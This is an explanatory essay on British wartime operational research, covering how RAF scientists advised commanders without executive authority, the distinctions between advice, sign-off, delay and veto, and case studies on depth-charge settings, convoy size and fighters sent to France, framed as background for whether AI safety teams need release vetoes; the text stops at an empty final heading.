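# Scientific advice without executive authority: wartime operational research and the question of a veto for AI safety teams

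## What was operational research, and who took decisions in a wartime command?

Operational research is the scientific study of real operations to help the people in charge decide how to run them. It took shape in Britain shortly before and during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force (RAF), and later the Army and Navy, brought scientists into work that only officers had done before. Using counts and comparisons, the scientists studied how many bombers reached their targets, how often patrol aircraft sighted submarines, and where radar reports went wrong on their way to fighter controllers. They then recommended changes to the commander, who decided whether to make them. AI companies now face a related choice about whether the staff who test a model for danger should only advise on its release or should be able to stop it.

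Charles Kittel, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined operational research as "a scientific method for providing executives with a quantitative basis for decisions". An "executive" here is a person with the right to give the order. The National Research Council's *Operations Research* quoted the definition in 1951, in a report by a committee of American scientists meant to interest civilian managers in the method. Because this source is postwar, the definition is best read as a description of wartime practice, not as an instruction that anyone worked under.

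Robert Watson-Watt, who led the early development of British radar, defined operational research more narrowly. According to the official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), he required investigators to apply scientific method to real operations, whether recent, current or about to happen. The people responsible for those operations had to have requested the study, and it had to aim at conducting similar operations better and more economically in future. The requirement for a request is probably too strict, since a 1943 memorandum from the head of one section lists, among the ordinary reasons for writing a report, that the scientists felt they should.

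### From radar to tactics

Armed forces had consulted scientists before. In the First World War the Admiralty, which ran the Navy, called in a team that included the physicist Ernest Rutherford to help counter German submarines (U-boats). But military and civilian scientists had mostly invented and improved equipment, and nobody had studied tactics systematically.

Radar changed this, because it was useless without a new way of working around it. It could detect an aircraft many miles out, but somebody had to turn a stream of rough and conflicting readings into an instruction that a fighter pilot could follow. Henry Tizard, Rector of Imperial College in London, chaired the committee that the Air Ministry had set up at the end of 1934 to look for scientific help against bombers. In 1936, at his prompting, a small team of RAF officers began working on interception at Biggin Hill airfield. Their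 scientific officer was Basil Dickins, later the head of the scientists at Bomber Command. Over the next eighteen months to two years, the team developed the method that Fighter Command used in the Battle of Britain.

A second team, based at the Bawdsey radar research station on the Suffolk coast, worked on filtering, the RAF's term for comparing reports from several radar stations and settling on one track for each group of aircraft. As part of this work, the team assessed the people at the screens and found that RAF operators with six months' practice, at two or three hours a day, did better than the scientists who had built the system. The name "operational research" dates from the air exercises of 1938, and the Air Ministry history tentatively traces it to A. P. Rowe, the station's superintendent.

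At first the name meant only this fitting of radar into air tactics. By 1941, according to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, a short guide from the field's professional society, it covered research to help officers develop tactics and plan operations, whether or not new technology was involved. Much of that research was data gathering and basic statistics. The advanced mathematics students now associate with the subject came mostly after the war. Tizard wanted scientific method applied to all military activity, and he had allies in a loose group of younger academics, according to *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994). In July 1940 these academics published a paperback, *Science in War*, complaining that the services used scientists for technical matters and hardly at all for strategy and tactics.

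The radio aid Gee illustrates how operational research differed from weapons design. In 1941 British bombers found their way over Germany at night largely by dead reckoning, working out their position from speed, heading and time. The Telecommunications Research Establishment, the laboratory into which Bawdsey had grown, did the design work, developing Gee so that a navigator could fix his position. The scientists at Bomber Command went through navigators' logs and found that on 61 per cent of a sample of 178 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) the navigator had completed the trip without obtaining a fix. After Gee came into use in March 1942, they compared its first five months with the previous seven. Against German coastal towns, the share of aircraft that reached and attacked the target area had risen from 33 to 44 per cent. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of Gee, since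 Bomber Command had also acquired a new commander and begun to concentrate its aircraft over the target, but the scientists still learned much more from it than they could have on a test bench.

Secrecy also separated the two kinds of work. The signals, track charts and combat reports needed for such a study usually could not leave the headquarters, as the physicist Patrick Blackett pointed out in a 1941 memorandum, so the analysis had to happen in or near the operations room. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, which developed and supplied the equipment, never much liked this arrangement. In 1943 its director of scientific research argued that the ministry, as the "producer", should appoint and control all the scientists working for the Air Ministry. The Air Staff, the RAF's central planning body, refused, arguing that operational research was a different activity from technical advice.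 In the summer of 1945 the two sides agreed that the Air Ministry's scientific adviser would take over advice on using equipment, while the Ministry of Aircraft Production would keep advice on research, development and production.

### Inside a command

An RAF command was a large formation with one main task. Fighter Command defended Britain against air attack, Bomber Command attacked Germany, and Coastal Command protected shipping and hunted U-boats. Each had a commander-in-chief, with a headquarters under him, then groups, then the flying squadrons. His air staff, serving officers organised into branches such as operations, intelligence, signals and navigation, prepared his plans and turned his decisions into orders. From 1941, each headquarters had an operational research section alongside these branches, a group of scientists whose head answered to the commander-in-chief for their work.

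| Headquarters | Formed | First head | Size or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter Command | September 1939; took the name operational research section in June 1941 | Harold Larnder | 63 scientific officers in 1943 |
| Coastal Command | June 1941 | Patrick Blackett | never more than about 25 members |
| Bomber Command | September 1941 | Basil Dickins | 36 members at the end of 1942; 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants by 1944 |
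| Admiralty | January 1942 | Patrick Blackett | one department in London, which sent observers out to naval commands |

Larnder was a communications engineer who had worked around the world for the International Standard Electric Corporation before he joined the staff at Bawdsey. Blackett had sat on Tizard's committee, and in September 1940 he started a research group, known as "Blackett's Circus", at the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command. He moved to Coastal Command in March 1941 and to the Admiralty in January 1942. E. J. Williams, also a physicist, succeeded him at Coastal Command and wrote the best-known study by the operational research section there, on why air attacks were sinking so few U-boats.

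Each command had its own reason for wanting scientists. Fighter Command needed help with radar, which almost no RAF officer yet understood. In the summer of 1941 the Prime Minister's statistical staff examined photographs from night bombing raids and concluded that only about a quarter of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. That August Bomber Command's commander-in-chief, Richard Peirse, asked for a section to work out how to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. By the end of March 1945 the RAF had 200 scientific officers doing operational research in its commands at home and overseas.

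Engineers and physicists generally made the best operational researchers, but Fighter Command's section also employed botanists, graduates in English and geography, a senior man from an insurance company, and a mineralogist who became an expert on the alignment of guns. Those who worked at home remained civilians. The head of a section normally held a grade equivalent to wing commander, which put him below the heads of the air staff branches whose work he might be criticising. His title of scientific adviser to the commander-in-chief, and his direct access to him, made up for this. At Bomber Command, the section reported day to day to the Senior Air Staff Officer, the commander's chief staff officer, but Dickins, its head, kept his direct access to the commander-in-chief at all times.

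Operational research sections came to answer to their commanders partly by chance, because of Sholto Douglas's temperament. Larnder's group formally belonged to the Air Ministry, but Douglas, who led Fighter Command from late 1940, insisted that it answer to him for its work. The sections at Coastal and Bomber Commands followed that precedent.

The routine after a night raid shows how Bomber Command divided the work. When the crews landed, an intelligence officer in each squadron questioned them and filled in a form, standard throughout the command from April 1942, which recorded the target attacked, the time, height and heading, what the bomb aimer had in his sight, and any damage from guns or fighters. The forms went up through the groups to headquarters, where the intelligence branch plotted the photographs that the bombers had taken as they attacked, to establish where each aircraft had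 actually been. For larger analyses of a raid, the scientists combined all this in a chart with a column for every minute and a half-inch square for every aircraft, so big that they called it the "Table-cloth". In reports that circulated within the command, they used such material to judge whether the tactics had worked, explain any failures and recommend changes. Meanwhile, the air staff planned the next raid, partly using the scientists' figures, and the commander-in-chief gave the order for it.

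Fighter Command's scientists worked closer to operations. In the first months of the war they kept a continuous watch in the filter room at Stanmore, beside the officers who were learning to run it, and investigated almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. One of them noticed that the tracks of low-flying German aircraft off the Thames estuary tended to fade at particular points, and suggested to the naval liaison officer next door that the aircraft might be laying mines there. The Admiralty acted at once. The tracks proved a far from reliable guide, but the Navy kept asking for them, and the scientists supplied them until they could hand the job to RAF staff.

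The Army put its main operational research group under the Ministry of Supply, which, as Copp observes, left the scientists with very little direct connection to the army they were studying. Late in 1943 the Army's scientific adviser asked General Bernard Montgomery, who was about to command the British and Canadian armies in Normandy, whether he would like a small team to observe his battles. Montgomery is said to have replied, "I observe my own battles." He eventually accepted a scientific adviser on his staff and a larger research section, but he would not let the scientists in England see operational information.

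### Advice, decision and the power to stop

Several kinds of power are easy to confuse here, and a single proposal will separate them. In 1941 Coastal Command's aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater. Crews dropped them with a fuse that fired after a short delay, or one that water pressure set off at a chosen depth, usually 100 to 150 feet. Suppose the scientists conclude from the records of past attacks that the charges should go off much nearer the surface. (Williams did conclude this, and the change mattered a great deal.)

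Their report is *advice*. An adviser may investigate and recommend but may not order or forbid anything, so the report does not itself change the depth-charge settings. The commander-in-chief makes the *decision* to order the new setting, keep the old one, or try the new one on a few squadrons first. He also bears *responsibility* for the result. If he orders the shallow setting and U-boats escape because of it, his superiors will ask him, not Williams, to explain. *Executive authority* is the right to give the order, together with responsibility for what follows.

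A standing instruction could instead require that the scientist heading the research section approve any new setting before it came into use. This is *sign-off*, an approval without which an action may not go ahead. The commander's order would no longer be enough, and the scientist could hold up any new setting by not signing.

A *power to delay* is narrower. The scientist can hold back the new setting until someone has addressed a stated concern, for instance until trials have shown that a shallow explosion will not damage the low-flying aircraft that dropped the charge. His power over the matter ends once the trial results are satisfactory.

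With a *veto*, the scientist can forbid the shallow setting after the commander and his staff have approved it, and they cannot override him. If he says nothing, the new setting goes ahead, whereas under sign-off his silence would block it. In practice, sign-off is weaker than a veto if the commander can waive the missing signature or appoint a more obliging signatory. Otherwise, a refusal to sign stops the change just as firmly as a veto would.

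All three are powers to stop something. Williams wanted to bring in the shallow setting, and none of them would have enabled him to do that. He would have needed executive authority, and even the commander's was limited. No fuse that would fire at 25 feet was available until July 1942, and the Admiralty, not the Air Staff, allocated the more powerful explosives that the scientists also wanted. The RAF's sections had no formal power to stop an operation either. Senior scientists could strongly influence how a command fought, but according to the Air Ministry history they "rarely, if ever" acted as anything other than advisers.

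## What exactly did the rule ask of the scientist and of the commander?

The terms on which scientists and commanders divided the work come from a handful of memoranda, the instructions that founded the sections, and the habits of particular headquarters, not from a single order. Blackett wrote the two most useful texts. The first is a 1941 note, "Scientists at the Operational Level", which the Air Ministry history prints as an appendix. The second is a 1950 article, reprinted as "The Scope of Operational Research" in *Studies of War, Nuclear and Conventional* (Blackett, 1962). The article is weaker evidence of what anyone had agreed to during the war, because Blackett was by then describing good practice with hindsight, whereas in 1941 he was arguing for something that barely existed.

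### Data in exchange for advice

In the 1941 note, Blackett described an exchange in which the operational staff would give the scientists its records and its view of the war, and the scientists would analyse the records and give advice on matters that the services' technical laboratories did not handle. He had two reasons for thinking that officers could not do this themselves, neither of which implies that a scientist would make a better commander. Many operations involved probability and the theory of errors, in which officers generally had no training, and the ablest officers were in posts where they gave orders and had no time for detailed analysis.

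Blackett then described a typical study. The scientists take the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and work out what the attacks achieved. Next they "explain" the results, by which he meant relating them numerically to the other facts of the operation and to the known performance of the weapons. Only after that do they consider how a change of tactics might help. He thought working out the results was enormously valuable by itself, because operational staffs quite often did not know what they were achieving. The section would leave the day's news to others unless the staff specifically asked for help with it.

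One of his examples shows why the work needed trained people. A technical department has calculated that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. In action, over some period, A scores two successes and B scores four. Does this prove that B is the better weapon? Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly x hits in a period when the average number is m:

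P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!

He did not do the calculation for this example, but it is simple. Suppose crews used the two weapons equally often. If A really is 50 per cent better, each success has a 60 per cent chance of being A's, and A will get two or fewer of six successes about 18 per cent of the time. The record is therefore evidence against A, but it does not rule out that A is the better weapon.

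Blackett admitted that the scientist would often find that the common-sense view had been right. The scientist could still give people more confidence in it by backing it with numbers. If officers disagreed about whether A or B was better, he might be able to show that A was so many per cent better in January and so many per cent worse in June. Blackett hoped this sort of thinking would help the services avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

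Some of his proposals were impossible without willing officers. New weapons reached the squadrons almost untested, so he wanted everyone to treat the first months of use as a continuation of the trials. Scientists and controllers could sometimes arrange operations to settle a doubtful point, such as which pattern of anti-submarine sweep worked best. He also wanted the staff and the scientists to work out together what new equipment the command should ask for. The scientists would tell the laboratories what operations were like, and tell the staff what the laboratories could make.

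### Recommending only what one would do oneself

By 1950 Blackett had a stricter idea of advice. In his view, the scientist may watch officers make decisions, ask why they chose A over B, and look for problems nobody has posed. But he should recommend only actions he would take himself if he were in charge. Without that conviction he should keep quiet: "Silence here is better than academic doubt." The nearest wartime equivalent is Larnder's 1943 paper on reports, in which he asked his section to make positive recommendations wherever they applied.

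In the example of the two weapons, an adviser who lists options can report that A is better on paper, that B has done better lately, and that the sample is small. All of this is true, but the commander still has to equip his squadrons with one or the other. The conviction test requires the scientist to put himself in the commander's position. If, before seeing the combat record, he thought it four times as likely that A was 50 per cent better than B as that B was 50 per cent better than A, his odds on A start at 4 to 1. A record of two successes for A and four for B is 2.25 times as probable if B is the better weapon, so those odds fall to a little under 2 to 1. He would probably keep A if the choice were his, and he should say so, although no scientific journal would accept evidence that weak.

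The test therefore sets a different standard from proof. An academic can usually wait for more data without much harm, but a commander who waits is choosing to send his aircraft out tomorrow with the old weapon. The scientist must also consider drawbacks that do not appear in his figures, such as retraining crews or using up a scarce explosive. He can hardly do that from a distance, so he needs the freedom to watch decisions and ask about them. He is also more likely to be plainly wrong when he tells the commander what to do than when he only lists options.

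Wartime research groups already looked for problems that nobody had posed to them. Blackett observed that in most of the important cases the groups had found the vital problems themselves. The historian Stephen Budiansky cites this remark about the study of convoy size, and the Naval Submarine League extends it to the work on depth charges. Some senior officers wanted scientists to keep to their own trade, and one air marshal wrote that they "must stick to their lasts". But a section that only answered questions would have learned little that the staff did not already suspect. It could also turn into an office for routine figures, a constant danger according to the Air Ministry history. Coastal Command's scientists refused such work and had a small separate unit do it.

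However, the preference for silence can hide risks from the commander. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a one in ten chance that a new depth-charge setting will damage the aircraft that drops it. If he would accept that risk himself, then on a strict reading of the test he recommends the setting and does not dwell on his doubt. The commander, who will answer for the losses, might have refused the risk if he had known about it. A list of options protects him by letting him decide for himself what is acceptable. The test is probably best read as a limit on recommendations only. The scientist would still have to report the facts he had found, which Blackett had valued for their own sake in 1941.

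Bomber Command's scientists did something like this when they worked on radio counter-measures, the jamming and deception of German radar. A new airborne jammer might hide the bombers or give the enemy a signal to find them by, and nobody knew enough about German equipment to calculate which effect would be greater. The scientists contributed ideas and assessed measures already in use. They also had the special task of giving committee members a clear, balanced account of the facts from every source, so that the members could see what they had to judge. This was much closer to listing options than to the conviction test, and it seems right for a case where the main uncertainty lay outside the scientists' own data.

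### What the commander owed in return

The commander had to decide, and he was free to accept advice in full or in part, put it off or refuse it. The scientists at Bomber Command had long worried that the raids followed too regular a pattern, and had recommended splitting the bombers into small forces or sending them by two widely separated routes. Headquarters saw the value of the idea but would not change tactics until it was satisfied that the old ones were outworn. Arthur Harris, commander-in-chief since February 1942, ordered the change early in 1944, after several bad losses. He was quicker to agree in June 1944, when the scientists proposed attacking the Ruhr on light midsummer nights with 300 aircraft, in six waves of 50 flying by different routes.

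John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, accepted only part of the advice he received. Williams had argued that air patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic, would decide the whole campaign against the U-boats. In March Slessor strengthened the patrols without reducing air cover for convoys or the bombing of Germany. He had to weigh the Bay patrols against other demands on the same aircraft.

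The commander also had to make sure that advice could reach him. Direct access mattered because a branch chief who outranked the head of the section might otherwise have buried a report that criticised him. Most scientists would have preferred equal rank with the officers they dealt with. Late in the war the heads of sections moved up a grade and held the honorary rank of group captain.

Civilian status was meant to protect the scientists' impartiality, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. The head of Fighter Command's section thought senior officers would usually listen to an expert who knew his job. Joining the service would have solved problems over pay, transport and compensation for injury. Scientists overseas did wear uniform and hold honorary commissions, but the head of the Mediterranean section took the opposite view. He found that uniform brought none of its supposed privileges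 and made it harder to approach ordinary airmen as equals. This was a practical problem because much of what the scientists needed to know came from the people who flew the aircraft and worked the equipment.

Direct access to the commander was of limited use if the scientists were cut off from everyone else. In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved briefly from the headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, away from the operations and intelligence branches. Its work soon fell below standard, and it later moved back. Distance may not have been the only cause, because routine statistical work had also enlarged the section's staff and lowered its quality. A clearer case comes from Coastal Command, where a meeting with no scientist present decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge. The Air Ministry history judges this "almost certainly a mistake", and the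 depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war.

Access also did not ensure that a scientist would use it well. Freeman Dyson, who worked under Dickins, later said in recordings for Web of Stories that Dickins never told Harris anything unwelcome.

### Written duties and custom

The most important term was that scientists would not give orders, but hardly anybody wrote it down. The instruction that founded Bomber Command's section in September 1941 gave it the job of analysing operations, looking for weak points in the German defences and finding the causes of casualties "so that steps can be taken to reduce them". It does not specify who would take the steps, presumably because everyone in a military headquarters already knew that commanders would.

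The physicist George Thomson, who became the Air Ministry's first scientific adviser in November 1943, came closer to stating the principle. He was describing the Joint Technical Warfare Committee, a War Cabinet body on which the services' scientific advisers sat with senior staff officers. Its function was to supply definite pieces of data and not detailed plans, "much less to try and fight a General's battle for him". But Thomson was writing about a committee in London, not setting terms for the sections at the commands.

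The duties on each side, and the authority for them, were as follows.

| Duty | Who owed it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what operations achieve and explain it in numbers | Scientist | Blackett's note of 1941 |
| Look for problems that nobody has posed | Scientist | Wartime custom; later Blackett's article of 1950 |
| Recommend only what he would do if he were in charge | Scientist | Blackett's article of 1950 |
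| Leave the order to the commander | Scientist | Custom |
| Supply the records and the operational outlook | Commander and staff | Blackett's note of 1941 |
| See the head of the section whenever he asks | Commander | Standing arrangement in the home commands |
| Bring the scientists into staff meetings | Commander and staff | Custom, sometimes neglected |
| Decide, and answer for the result | Commander | The ordinary duty of command |

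Because so much rested on custom, a section's position depended heavily on the commander-in-chief's attitude. The scientists won recognition fairly easily in Britain but found it harder overseas. Some felt that the Air Ministry should have done more, particularly in the Mediterranean, to define what a section was for and how many people it should have.

### Where practice blurred the line

The Air Ministry history's conclusion that senior scientists "rarely, if ever" went beyond advice should be treated with some caution. The history draws mainly on accounts that the sections prepared for the ministry after the war, when it was also asking their heads about the future of operational research. The heads had little reason to boast that they had been in charge. The history also describes several episodes that are hard to call advice.

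The clearest cases come from the scientists' watch in the filter room at Stanmore. The early stations measured height poorly, and two of them would often disagree about the same aircraft. Members of the section stood beside the filterers and gave them heights, and sometimes did the filtering themselves. Once, the stations gave conflicting heights for a German Dornier 17 bomber approaching the Lincolnshire coast, with at least one putting it at 5,000 feet. The scientist on watch settled on 18,000 feet. He did not send the fighters, but his estimate determined where they looked, and they found the bomber at that height.

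Scientists also wrote instructions that others had to follow. When Fighter Command revised its Battle Orders in 1940, G. A. Roberts, who had studied its operations rooms since before the war, wrote almost all of the parts on the duties of their staff. The command also issued its scientists' manuals on airborne radar. These were largely the uncredited work of E. J. Smith, who had qualified as a radar operator and flown against the enemy. In March 1943 Coastal Command accepted a recommendation to space depth charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, and issued the scientists' report as a tactical memorandum.

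In each of these cases the command kept the formal authority. Roberts's paragraphs bound nobody until Fighter Command issued them, and it could have removed them. This power was a check only to the extent that someone at the headquarters could judge the paragraphs. Coastal Command's officers knew a great deal about attacking U-boats and often argued with their scientists about it. In 1940 very few RAF officers understood radar well enough to do the same, so Fighter Command probably approved the text because it trusted the people who had drafted it.

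The scientists came closest to real executive authority in training. A member of Fighter Command's section was in charge of the course for new plotters, the members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force who marked aircraft positions on the tables, at a school in Leighton Buzzard until the RAF took the school over in February 1940. The scientists' watch in the filter room ended similarly, once there were trained officers to replace them.

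## How did scientists change operations they could not order?

Outside the filter room and the training schools, a scientist who wanted to change an operation had to persuade an officer to change it. Three cases show how this worked: the depth at which Coastal Command's depth charges exploded, the size of Atlantic convoys, and the number of fighters that Britain sent to France in May 1940. The evidence is good for the depth charges, fair for the convoys, where much of it comes from Blackett himself, and poor for the fighters.

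### The depth of a depth charge

The scientists chose this problem themselves, but they were not the first to notice it. A paper of December 1939, probably by another group of RAF analysts, had pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when aircraft attacked them. Coastal Command's air staff also knew that surfaced boats were the best targets. Yet crews kept dropping depth charges that exploded at 100 to 150 feet.

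That setting was chosen to match the depth a U-boat could reach before the aircraft arrived overhead. On average, the aircraft arrived about 50 seconds after the boat disappeared, McCue explains in *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name. Williams objected that hardly anyone could hit this average U-boat, because it could turn as it dived and the airmen could not see where it went. At six knots, about ten feet a second, a boat can be up to 150 feet from where it vanished after 15 seconds, and up to 500 feet away after 50. The area in which it might be is then eleven times as large as it was at 15 seconds, and its depth is uncertain too.

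Some U-boats, however, did not get away in time. According to the mathematician Körner, a submarine in training could submerge fully within 25 seconds of the warning gong, but only if its lookouts had seen the aircraft. Williams went through the reports of attacks up to August 1941 and found that in about 40 per cent of them the aircrew could still see the boat as they attacked, or had lost sight of it less than 15 seconds before. He estimated that each of these boats was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer, so together they accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the possible kills.

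The standard 250-pound charge had a lethal radius of only 15 to 20 feet. Set to explode at 100 feet, it could destroy a U-boat between about 80 and 120 feet down but posed little danger to one on the surface. Crews were using this setting even though they could not find boats at the depths it suited. By the assessments of the time, about 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk it, and a further 15 per cent had damaged it. Williams advised the command to concentrate on boats that were slow to dive, set the charges shallower and drop them closer together.

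According to the Air Ministry history, the section's early analyses often contradicted RAF doctrine and the beliefs of the operational staff. On this question, however, the staff already accepted half the argument. The main obstacle was equipment, because no charge available at the time of the study would go off shallower than 100 feet.

The obvious alternative was a bigger explosion, and the Admiralty was keen on it, according to Lancaster University's account, which follows a 1946 book by C. H. Waddington, who later headed the section. If a U-boat is equally likely to be anywhere in a volume of water, the chance of catching it inside the lethal sphere rises with the cube of the radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would give about 73 per cent more kills. But the scientists found that the force of an explosion fell off with distance faster than the Admiralty believed. No practical charge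 exploding at 100 feet would kill a boat on the surface. The scientists still pressed Coastal Command to obtain better explosives, and had to wait while the Admiralty gave priority to torpedoes and to the charges that ships fired from mortars.

The Admiralty accepted the case for a shallower setting and had reduced the depth to 50 feet by the end of 1941, about four months after the last attacks in Williams's study. The scientists thought this was still too deep, especially because fuse errors could make the charges explode nearer 65 feet. Charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, arrived in April 1942, and the 25-foot fuse followed in July. The change took nearly a year from analysis to full adoption.

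Popular accounts make the improvement sound much quicker than it was. One HistoryNet article, about American scientists and a setting of 75 feet, says attacks "instantly" became five times as lethal. Another says small changes doubled or tripled lethality "in a single leap". The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* says the sinking rate improved immediately. Increases of this size are believable, but not that they happened so fast. On Lancaster University's figures, 7 per cent of attacks in the second half of 1942 sank a U-boat. That is seven times the 1 per cent of definite sinkings in Williams's study, but only twice the 3.5 per cent that includes probable ones. The starting figure is also uncertain, since the historian Colin Baxter counts only one sinking by Coastal Command before 1942.

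The shallow setting does not explain all of the improvement either. Baxter rightly emphasises the new explosive, Torpex. If Torpex had enlarged the lethal radius by 20 per cent and nothing else had changed, a success rate of 3.5 per cent would have risen to about 6 per cent under the cube rule. However, a somewhat larger explosion at 100 feet would still have missed every boat on the surface. Torpex was therefore of little use without the new fuse, and nobody can neatly divide the improvement between them.

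Camouflage probably also helped. The scientists had found that at least 60 per cent of the U-boats sighted up to May 1941 had seen the aircraft first, and by the end of that year Coastal Command had painted the undersides of its anti-submarine aircraft white. This probably let crews catch more boats on the surface. By 1944 about 40 per cent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, up from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941, though the section claimed only part of the credit for the rise.

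### The size of a convoy

Blackett's group at the Admiralty came to study convoy size after measuring how well escort ships and aircraft protected merchant ships. It had found, for instance, that about eight hours of air cover a day cut losses by a third. But the Navy could not count on getting more aircraft soon, and in the autumn of 1942 its losses were crippling. The group looked for something the Admiralty could change quickly, and turned to how it organised convoys.

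According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that quotes Blackett's account at length, the Admiralty believed at the time that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It thought about 40 ships was the best size and did not allow more than 60. Each convoy was supposed to have three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, but nobody seemed to know where this formula came from.

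Blackett noticed that the Admiralty's escort formula did not fit its belief that large convoys were more dangerous. Under the formula, three convoys of 20 ships would have five escorts each, or 15 in all, but the same 60 ships sailing together would have only nine. If the Admiralty really held that belief, it should have given large convoys more protection per ship.

The group then sorted two years of convoy records by the number of ships in each convoy. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships, with an average of 32, had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships. Larger convoys, with an average of 54, had lost 1.1 per cent. U-boats had therefore sunk roughly the same number of ships per convoy whatever its size, an average of 0.8 in the smaller convoys and 0.6 in the larger ones.

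On its own this comparison was weak evidence for changing the rules, because the large convoys might have been safer for some other reason, such as speed. ibiblio's *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of an American naval operations research report, shows that eastbound convoys sailing at 9½ knots between August 1942 and January 1943 lost 1.3 per cent of their ships, while those sailing at 7 knots lost 4.6 per cent, although both kinds averaged about 40 ships. This gap is wider than the one Blackett had found between large and small convoys.

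Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, so his group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly by studying what captured U-boat crews had said. It broke down the risk to a single merchant ship like this:

chance of being sunk = chance that a U-boat sights the convoy × chance that it gets through the escorts × share of the convoy that it then sinks

The chance of a sighting was nearly the same for large and small convoys. A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Once inside, it sank the same number of ships from either kind of convoy, because it always had more targets than it could attack. According to the American report, extra columns of ships gave a torpedo nothing more to hit, because its range of 5,000 yards let it cross only three or four columns.

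Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, while escorts guard its perimeter. If each ship takes up an area a, then a circular convoy of n ships has an area of na and a perimeter of 2√(πna). Doubling the number of ships doubles the area but multiplies the perimeter by only √2, an increase of about 41 per cent. Suppose that each ship takes up a fifth of a square mile and that each convoy loses 0.8 ships on average, as the smaller convoys had.

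| | Two convoys of 40 ships | One convoy of 80 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 8 square miles each | 16 square miles |
| Perimeter | 10.0 miles each | 14.2 miles |
| Escorts needed for one every 1.4 miles | 7 each, 14 in all | 10 |
| Convoys for the U-boats to find | 2 | 1 |
| Expected sinkings | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of the 80 ships lost | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |

The single large convoy loses half as many ships and frees four escorts for other work. If all 14 escorts stay with it, there is one for every mile of perimeter, and fewer U-boats should get through.

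The exact reduction in losses from larger convoys depends on the assumptions. The American report assumed, as a rough rule, that the range at which U-boats detected a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships. A convoy of 80 would then be 26 per cent more likely to be sighted than a convoy of 40, and combining two convoys of 40 would cut losses by 37 per cent instead of half. Much longer-range torpedoes would also have weakened the case for large convoys, since they could have crossed more columns of ships. But the American figures for wolf-pack attacks, in which several U-boats converged on one convoy, fit Blackett's pattern fairly well. In 1941 and 1942 such attacks sank an average of 4.8 ships from convoys of 15 to 24, 6.1 from convoys of 35 to 44, and 4.9 from convoys of 45 to 54. Two attacks on still larger convoys sank an average of nine ships, but more U-boats took part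 in them.

According to McCue, Blackett tested his own conviction before advising the change by asking what size of convoy he would want his children to be in if they had to sail to America. McCue adds that another analyst worked out the argument about area and perimeter only afterwards, although Weapons and Warfare includes the finding about escorts per mile in the evidence that the group had gathered beforehand. If McCue is right, Blackett was willing to rely on a statistical pattern that he could not yet fully explain.

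The Admiralty agreed after "some weeks of earnest argument" and issued new orders in the spring of 1943, perhaps six months after the group had begun its search. Convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic, and one in 1944 had 186. Losses then fell dramatically, as McCue writes, but more long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar reached the Atlantic at about the same time, and the U-boats withdrew from the main convoy routes in May. In one of the battles that drove them off, the escorts were defending ONS5, a convoy of only 42 ships. The larger convoys probably saved many ships, but the monthly losses do not show how many.

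### Fighters for France

The War Cabinet made the third decision over several days. Hugh Dowding led Fighter Command when Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. According to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the official history of home defence, he needed at least about 52 squadrons that spring. He had 51 at home, and another six were already in France. By 16 May, according to Weapons and Warfare, he had only 36 at home, many of them seriously short of aircraft, and Britain was under pressure to send more to France.

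As operational researchers usually tell the story, Dowding turned to Larnder's section just before he was due to put his case to the government. The scientists compared the daily losses in France with the supply of replacements and drew a graph of how quickly the fighter force would shrink, which Dowding took with him. The calculation is simple, since a force of F aircraft that loses L a day and receives R replacements a day will have F − (L − R)t aircraft left after t days. With invented figures, a force of 400 that loses 20 a day and receives 5 will be down to 100 in 20 days. According to *‘Battle of Britain Despatch’ by Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding*, an RAF commentary on his official report, the actual losses over the whole campaign were 386 Hurricanes and 67 Spitfires, including those lost while covering the evacuations.

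Dowding appeared before the War Cabinet. In his despatch, which The Gazette published, he wrote that his "arguments prevailed" and that the government decided to send no more fighters except to cover the final evacuation. He mentions no scientist or graph in that passage.

The order of events also makes it hard to say how much the graph mattered. Historians usually date the meeting to 15 May. On the 16th Dowding was still demanding to know how far the Air Staff would let the home defences run down. Churchill, who had flown to France, telegraphed for more squadrons to go there. He cancelled the order three days later, according to Aviation Classics' *The letter that changed the course of history*, and all but three of the Hurricane squadrons based overseas came home. The government therefore settled the matter days after the meeting, and the collapse of the French front may have mattered more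 than anything Dowding had brought with him. His dispute with the Air Ministry had begun before May, so at most the scientists strengthened a case he was already making.

Some historians doubt that Dowding was right. *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France: A Failure to Commit* describes 10 to 15 May as a lost opportunity for British air power. The German plan depended on crossing the Meuse by the end of 13 May, and the Allies had a few days to attack the advancing columns. Weapons and Warfare also criticises Dowding, saying he did not even want his fighters to protect the Army.

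A graph of fighter losses could not resolve this disagreement. It showed how much sending more squadrons would weaken Fighter Command, but not what those squadrons might achieve in France or how much worse off Britain would be if France fell. Dowding was responsible for the defence of Britain, so he naturally cared most about Fighter Command's losses. The War Cabinet also had to weigh the possible gains in France and the consequences of a French defeat.

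### Why the advice carried weight

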